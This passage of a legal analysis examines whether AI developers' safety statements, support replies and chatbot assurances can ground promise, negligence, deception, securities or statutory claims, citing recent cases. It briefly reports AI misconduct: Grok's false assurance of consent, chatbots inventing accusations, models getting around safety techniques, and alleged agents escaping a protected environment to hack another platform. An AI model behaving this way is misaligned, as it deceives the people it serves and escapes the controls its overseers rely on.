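Consumer terms create further obstacles. They often contain an entire-agreement clause, which excludes anything outside the document from the contract. A developer would use it to argue that a user could not reasonably rely on a safety framework or a blog post. Companies also commonly cap damages and reserve the right to revise the terms. OpenAI's terms require arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court, and prohibit class actions, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* Arbitration may partly explain why there are so few rulings.

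These clauses bind only people who agreed to them. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that OpenAI puts its notice at the bottom of ChatGPT's homepage, where someone could send a message without seeing it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that the screens of xAI's chatbot, Grok, did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of terms that would have sent their disputes to Texas (Law360, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*).

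A plaintiff who escapes the terms in this way may weaken her own claim, since she can hardly say that she relied on a promise in a document she never noticed. A company that wants to hold a user to arbitration must insist that the terms are a contract, and then its own undertakings in them may be binding too. It could still argue that those undertakings are not definite enough, as Meta is doing, and a liability cap might limit what the user recovers unless a judge finds it unconscionable, as Judge White did with Meta's.

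### Replies to victims who complained

The AI cases most like Barnes involve a company answering one person about one problem. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint Edelson PC filed in a California state court, alleges that a San Francisco woman's former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and business contacts. OpenAI had already banned him once. In August 2025 it deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day. A day later it apologized and restored his account.

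Doe reported him on November 13 and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. The next day she received an email from OpenAI's support address, signed "Jomar," which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said that OpenAI was "carefully reviewing the information provided." She says she never heard from the company again. The man left her threatening voicemails that winter and texted her in January 2026 to ask who was going to kill her. Police arrested him later that month.

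Doe's case clearly resembles Barnes, but her evidence of a promise is weaker. Near the start of the complaint, her lawyers allege that OpenAI "promised to take 'appropriate action,'" but those words do not appear in their detailed description of the email. According to that description, OpenAI said what it was doing at the time and did not commit to a result. If nobody was reviewing her report, the statement was false, but that is a different claim from a broken promise.

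Doe's case also lacks reliance. Barnes called off a news story, but Doe's account doesn't mention anything she did or put off doing because of the email. If she had delayed seeking a protective order because she thought OpenAI was about to ban the man, her case would look much more like Barnes's, particularly since the worst threats came weeks after the reply.

Doe needed a promise less than Barnes did because she is suing over what OpenAI's own model wrote and its decision to restore an account, not over other people's posts. She also pleaded negligence and product liability directly. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This temporary emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI had promised anything.

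Ashley St. Clair alleges a much clearer assurance. St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on January 15, 2026, after what Fortune (2026) called a flood of deepfakes made by Grok and shared on Musk's social network, X. According to The Independent, St. Clair objected publicly when Grok put her in a bikini at a user's request, and the chatbot replied that it would not use or alter her images without her explicit consent. More sexual images followed. Her lawyers at C.A. Goldberg wrote of Grok's reply, "This was a lie." According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, she also says that X first told her the images broke no rules, then promised not to allow them without her consent. X then removed her verification mark and stopped her from earning money from her account, which she calls retaliation.

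Both assurances name a person and a specific thing that will not happen to her, so they are more definite than anything Osako said. It is unclear, however, whether xAI made Grok's promise at all. The company could argue that no employee intended it, but under Barnes a promise does not depend on private intentions, and xAI had put Grok on X to answer people. It is debatable whether a reasonable person would think a chatbot in a public thread can commit its developer to anything. X's own promise avoids this problem if a person wrote it. For either assurance, St. Clair would still need to show what she did, or refrained from doing, because she believed it.

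The New York court has not reached such questions. In January, a federal judge denied St. Clair's request for immediate relief and asked why the case should not be transferred to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal*, 2026). In July, the judge declined to pause the transfer while St. Clair challenged it (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). Meanwhile, xAI has sued St. Clair in Texas, alleging that she broke her own promise under its terms of service by suing in New York. In August, it asked the court to let that suit proceed (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

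### Smith v. Substack

At least one court has ruled on a chatbot's assurances, though the chatbot only handled customer support. In 2023, Smith sent Substack 20 to 30 emails about unflattering posts on a blog it hosted, and got no answer. In 2024, he asked Substack's support chatbot several times whether the company responds to complaints, and it told him, "Yes, we respond to all complaints." Substack still did not respond, and he sued for promissory estoppel.

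Magistrate Judge Alex Tse dismissed the claim for good. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?*, he found the promise too indefinite because the chatbot never said how or when Substack would respond. He wrote that, in theory, Substack was still not in breach. Smith had also failed to plead that he relied on the promise to his detriment. Smith later said that he had filed a new police complaint because of the chatbot's answers and then closed it, but Tse did not consider the wasted time and a phone call a substantial detriment. Some of the answers also came after Smith had filed that complaint.

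The reasoning on reliance is convincing, but the reasoning on timing seems too strict. California's Civil Code allows a reasonable time for performance when a contract specifies none, and Osako gave Barnes no date either. Tse did not rule out that a chatbot can make a promise for its owner. He treated its answers as he might have treated an employee's and found them insufficient, so a plaintiff with a more specific assurance and a real loss might still succeed.

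### One victim and three statements

This example keeps the victim the same and changes only the company's statement. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write threats and false reports about his former girlfriend. The company that developed the chatbot has published a commitment to pause any model whose safeguards aren't ready, and has told users that it will ban anyone who harasses others. When the woman reports him, an employee replies that the company will close his account that week. The company breaks all three promises.

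| Premise | Published commitment to pause | Statement that violators will be banned | Personal reply to her report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definite promise | Possibly, if the company defined the trigger and did not reserve a free hand to change it | Yes, if it said "will" and named the conduct, though it may have been addressing violators | Yes: a named account, an action and a deadline |
| Foreseeable reliance | More likely by governments and business customers than by her | Plausible for users who saw it when they signed up | Yes, since the company knows what she fears and has told her it will act |
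| Actual reliance | Almost certainly none | Only if she did something because of it | Likely, if she stopped looking for other help |
| Changed position and harm | None she could trace to the commitment | Difficult, since he could target her whether or not she used the service | For example, she delayed seeking a protective order and the threats continued |

Her claim based on the commitment to pause fails on actual reliance. Even if the company fixed every weakness in the wording, she would still have to explain what she did differently because of a document she had probably never read.

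A less obvious problem with the ban statement is that someone harmed through a chatbot often isn't a user of it, whereas YOLO's victims exposed themselves to harassment by joining the app. Even if this woman had signed up because the developer said it bans harassers, signing up would not have caused the harm, and closing her account would not have stopped her harasser. Only the personal reply connects the developer's words to something she might have done to protect herself.

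### Objections and replies

A statement to the public can contain promises, since a judge found them in Meta's terms, which went to everyone. But critics can fairly object that a safety framework has no promisee, because nobody has to accept it and it concerns risks to the world at large. Commitments made to a narrower audience are less open to this objection. The White House asked for the 2023 commitments and received them, so the government at least has a claim to be the promisee. The US government also signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to new models before and after release. If officials held off on imposing their own requirements because of such commitments, that might count as reliance by the government. A member of the public could use that reliance only by showing that the parties meant her to be able to enforce the deal.

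Business customers might rely on a safety framework, despite the related objection that hardly anyone does. A hospital could choose a more expensive model because its developer had committed to stricter testing, then spend heavily on building the model into its systems. The hospital would have changed its position because of the commitment, and could try to recover the money if the developer abandoned the tests. The claim's weakness is that a customer of that size usually negotiates a written contract. A court would ask why the hospital didn't include the commitment in the contract, and an entire-agreement clause might exclude the commitment altogether.

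Rival developers may be the best recipients of a commitment to pause. In version 3.0, Anthropic included commitments meant for situations where it can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions. If two developers exchanged such pledges, each would be giving something in return, so they could have an ordinary contract and would not need promissory estoppel. Such a contract might raise antitrust problems, and neither company would be obliged to sue on behalf of the public.

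The objection that companies can easily disclaim their promises is mostly right about published documents, as Anthropic's February revision shows, although customers and officials give less credit to a pledge that the company says it may not keep. Disclaimers also work less well for individual replies. A support worker will rarely tell a frightened person not to count on the answer, and a general clause in terms that person never accepted would not bind them. It is safer for the company to have its staff commit to nothing. OpenAI's email to Doe, which assured her that someone was "carefully reviewing" her report, already comes close to making no commitment.

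## Liability for safety statements without an enforceable promise

Doe pleaded negligence, so she could sue OpenAI without calling its email a promise. Barnes's negligence claim failed because Section 230 protected Yahoo from liability for profiles her ex-boyfriend had written. That defense may not be available to a company whose own model writes the harmful text. In that case, a safety statement too vague to be a promise can still help show that the company was careless. Regulators and investors can also sue over statements that no court would enforce as promises.

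### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 covers information that someone else provided. A chatbot user writes the prompt, but the developer's model writes the answer. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the statute, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the disputed content, according to Reason.

The most direct ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, from a federal court in California in March 2026. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking scam ads. Meta offers advertisers a tool that turns a typed message into new text and images, and the plaintiffs said the scammers had used it. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the false claims without the scammers' input, but he wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The same day,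 in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he held that Section 230 did protect Meta from plaintiffs who complained only that its algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. Goldman suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that *Bouck* could mean the statute rarely covers new text from a model.

The Bouck plaintiffs had also sued for breach of contract, citing Meta's terms of service. Seeborg dismissed that claim because the terms described preventing fraud only as an aspiration, although Judge White had found definite promises in Meta's terms six months earlier. The negligence claim survived at that stage, whereas in Barnes the Ninth Circuit barred the negligence claim and let the promissory estoppel claim proceed.

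Other courts have let claims over AI output proceed without deciding the Section 230 question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot company plausibly owed a duty of care to a minor who used its product, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The company had not raised Section 230, according to Fortune (2025). In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist Robert Starbuck sued over AI answers that falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google did not rely on Section 230 either, and Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court rejected its three arguments for dismissal, which concerned damages, publication and Google's state of mind.

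Starbuck's story also resembles Barnes's. After he complained publicly in 2023, a Google employee contacted him and corresponded with him by email. Two months later she wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and that she had resigned. Under Barnes, an attempt to help a particular person is not a promise. Starbuck sued only for defamation, which did not require one.

Section 230 might still protect a developer if a court treats the chatbot as a separate provider of information, so that its answers come from "someone else." The law professor Eugene Volokh objects, in Reason's account, that this immunity would leave a libeled person with nobody to sue. The data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune that courts will keep extending Section 230 as far as they can, but they don't seem to be extending it to a model's output. Daily Journal found no court that had explicitly done so. Crowell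 & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes the law as unsettled, and the ruling it cites in a platform's favor concerned AI that moderated users' posts. A developer's defense is probably weak when its model invents an accusation and stronger when the model repeats what a user or website wrote.

### Negligence and negligent undertaking

An injured person, or the family of someone who has died, can sue the company for negligence. They can recover damages if they show that it owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the harm.

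A usage policy can help such a plaintiff even if she can't enforce it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes Doe's allegation that she notified OpenAI that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT in ways "prohibited by OpenAI's own Usage Policies." She uses the policy as evidence that OpenAI already recognized this kind of use as dangerous. A company's internal rules don't set the legal standard of care, but a jury can usually consider them.

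The harder question is whether the company owed her a duty. American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's crime. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn.

Negligent undertaking could create liability without an enforceable promise, because the duty comes from a protective service that the company chose to perform. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes negligent undertaking as a claim separate from product liability and ordinary negligence.

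Publishing a safety commitment is probably not enough to start an undertaking. The Barnes court reasoned that undertaking something means doing it, so a plaintiff would need to show that the developer had begun the testing or monitoring it described. This is often easy to show because developers publish test results and ban accounts. The plaintiff must also have suffered physical harm, such as from a shooting or a suicide. The damage to Doe's reputation and the Bouck plaintiffs' losses do not qualify.

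The plaintiff must then show either increased risk or reliance. Courts often judge increased risk by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the company had never offered the service. A developer that tests a model carelessly and misses a danger has not made the model more dangerous than an untested one. The plaintiff would have a stronger case if she could show that the developer released the model only because of the botched test. Doe faces a similar difficulty over the account that OpenAI deactivated and then restored. Restoring it removed a protection, but OpenAI could argue that she was no worse off than if it had never monitored the user.

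Reliance may be easier to establish here than under promissory estoppel. Section 324A of the Restatement, a companion to the rule Barnes invoked, covers services that protect third parties, and it does not require the injured person to be the one who relied. Suppose a school stops checking students' chatbot conversations because the developer says its system detects signs of self-harm and alerts an adult. The developer runs the system carelessly and misses a student's messages, and the student is injured. The student may have a claim without having read the developer's statement, because the school relied on it. A commitment to pause training is much harder to use this way, since few people give up their own precautions because of such a commitment.

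OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), which covers twelve coordinated California suits. This argument could help OpenAI against product liability claims, but it would not settle an undertaking claim, because the relevant service there is the monitoring or testing, not the chatbot.

### Deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business that makes a statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to show that a customer relied on the statement or was hurt by it. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, but state attorneys general have similar powers under state laws, and many of those laws also let consumers sue. The FTC's usual remedy is an order to stop, with fines if the company later breaks the order.

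Four days after the White House announced its AI commitments in July 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the FTC could already enforce them. The companies had publicly affirmed the commitments, and some had repeated them on their websites. The FTC had brought many cases against companies that falsely said they followed a voluntary program, such as the Safe Harbor rules for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC also judges a statement by the net impression it makes on an ordinary consumer, so a company can still be liable even if a contract lawyer would notice the "wiggle room" in its wording.

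This argument largely avoids the problems of vagueness and reliance that defeat a promise claim, but the statement still has to matter to consumers. A pledge to tell users about a model's limitations easily meets that requirement. It is less clear that anyone chooses a chatbot because of how its developer guards the model weights. According to the article itself, most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have seldom tested the agency's reading of such statements.

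A developer can also change its plans honestly. Suppose it announces in January that outside experts will test every new model, then drops the plan in June. If it never intended to hire them, the statement was deceptive from the start. If it did intend to, the statement was true in January but becomes misleading if it is still online in July for new customers to read. The FTC does not need to prove intent to deceive, and it has treated failures to deliver on a promise as deception. A company that announces the change openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026, is much better placed against a deception claim. Customers who had already paid because of the old commitment would have the best complaint.

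The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents, according to press reports summarized by Bot Mutiny (2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena isn't an accusation. The FTC can also act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and whether a practice is unfair doesn't depend on what the company said.

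On the day of the FTC's demands, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls and protections for younger users.

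The word "safe" would probably be too general to enforce as a promise, as Grindr's "safe and secure environment" was. The states have a better chance because they can argue that the company's statements as a whole misled people about risks it knew of. OpenAI can reply that nobody takes "safe" to mean "harmless." Section 230 may not help OpenAI much, even where other people's content is involved. Massachusetts's highest court held that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims of unfair and deceptive practices against Meta (opinion reproduced in *Appendix to Extension Application*, 2026). The amounts can be large. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

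Florida sued first, in June. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs relies on the state's deceptive practices law and blames OpenAI's "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" for harms including shootings and suicides. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for an order halting the development of new models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. If OpenAI resumed training early, Florida could cite the statement as another that misled the public. If Florida had held back in court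 because of the statement, it might even argue that OpenAI had made a promise.

### Statutes that make a developer follow its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, removes most of the difficulties with promises. It requires large frontier developers, those that train the most computationally demanding models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework therefore breaks the law, whether or not anyone relied on the framework. It can still change the framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

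The statute also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and whether it is following its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect many sincere plans that a company later dropped. Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, and none of that money goes to a victim like Doe.

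New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including the duty to comply with a published framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations.

These penalties are small for the companies involved. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so $1 million is about eight minutes of its revenue. A public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules might cost it more than the fine, especially if other plaintiffs used the finding.

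The duty to comply also gives a company a reason to read its framework narrowly. In early 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. Although the statute made the framework binding, the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had committed to, much as judges have disagreed about Meta's terms.

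### Investors and Anthropic's prospectus

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, anyone who buys shares issued under a company's registration statement can sue if that document contained a material untruth or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Buyers need not prove that the company meant to mislead them, and usually need not have read the document. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price paid, and the company can reduce them by showing that something else caused the drop.

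For statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post or an interview, investors normally sue under a Securities and Exchange Commission rule against fraud. They must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They must also prove reliance, but courts can presume it when shares trade in an efficient market, on the theory that the price reflects the company's public statements. A shareholder who has never read a safety framework may therefore meet the reliance requirement, which would defeat the claim of the woman in the earlier example.

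In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that misaligned models could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also said that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques.

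Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will host outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right about the danger, investors might have a claim for a misleading omission, but it would be difficult to win against a company that mentioned human extinction. Playing down its willingness to pay for safety protects Anthropic, because an investor can't easily complain that the company failed to pause alone if it said that it wouldn't.

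Warnings protect a company less once the risk has materialized, because courts have found it misleading to say that something "could" happen when it already has. If Anthropic knew of a serious failure and its prospectus described it only as a possibility, the prospectus would hurt the company's defense. Investors would recover for the fall in the share price, but people harmed by the model would still need a claim of their own.

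Investors usually have to sue over false statements under federal law. Seeborg dismissed all of Bouck in June 2026 under a 1998 statute that bars most state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying securities. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false ads. Seeborg held that this argument made their suit one about Meta's own misstatements to investors, which the 1998 statute bars.

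### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence, Elon Musk's AI company, in a San Francisco state court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any more AI models, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026).

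They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing systems that break into other people's computers
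- releasing systems that their developers may be unable to control

They also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance because it endangers public health and interferes with people's use of their property, including computers. Private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law can obtain an injunction or get their money back, but not damages, and they must first show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the companies' systems, a kind of loss that the state's Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023.

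Unlike the states suing OpenAI, the nonprofits treat the companies' safety statements as true. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they describe the companies' warnings of catastrophe and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that there is a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." They also cite Anthropic's amended prospectus, in which the company said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

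These statements are good evidence that the companies knew about the risk. They are weaker evidence that any particular model is a nuisance today, since most are predictions about AI in general. In 2015, for example, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. A judge may give more weight to the nonprofits' account of recent incidents. The nonprofits allege that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice.

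Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no response filed in court and no ruling. An order stopping five companies from developing new models would be extraordinary, and a judge may well decide that legislators should make that decision.

### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

These cases could lead a company's lawyers to advise against making specific safety statements. YOLO would apparently have won its appeal if it had shown its users no warnings, and Meta defeated the contract claim in Bouck because its language was merely aspirational. The nonprofits are now quoting executives' candid statements about catastrophic risk against them. If every specific commitment creates a possible lawsuit, careful developers will publish vague ones, and the public will learn less about what they are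 doing. Companies may also hesitate to coordinate on safety. Bot Mutiny notes a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company illegally agreed to slow AI development.

This objection is strongest against promise claims, because a company can avoid them by not promising. It has less force against deception law, which lets a company say as much as it likes if what it says is accurate. Silence also gives little protection against negligence claims, since a developer that knows about a danger may be liable for failing to warn. And a company selling shares has to disclose its material risks. Anthropic may have given the nonprofits some of their evidence because omitting it from its disclosures would have exposed the company to claims by investors.

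A legislature can also require companies to make safety statements. Under SB 53, a large developer can't avoid liability by having no framework, and the framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, when it considers a risk too high and how it secures its model weights. But the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so it can comply by promising little and keeping those promises, unless the legislature also sets a minimum standard for the framework's contents.
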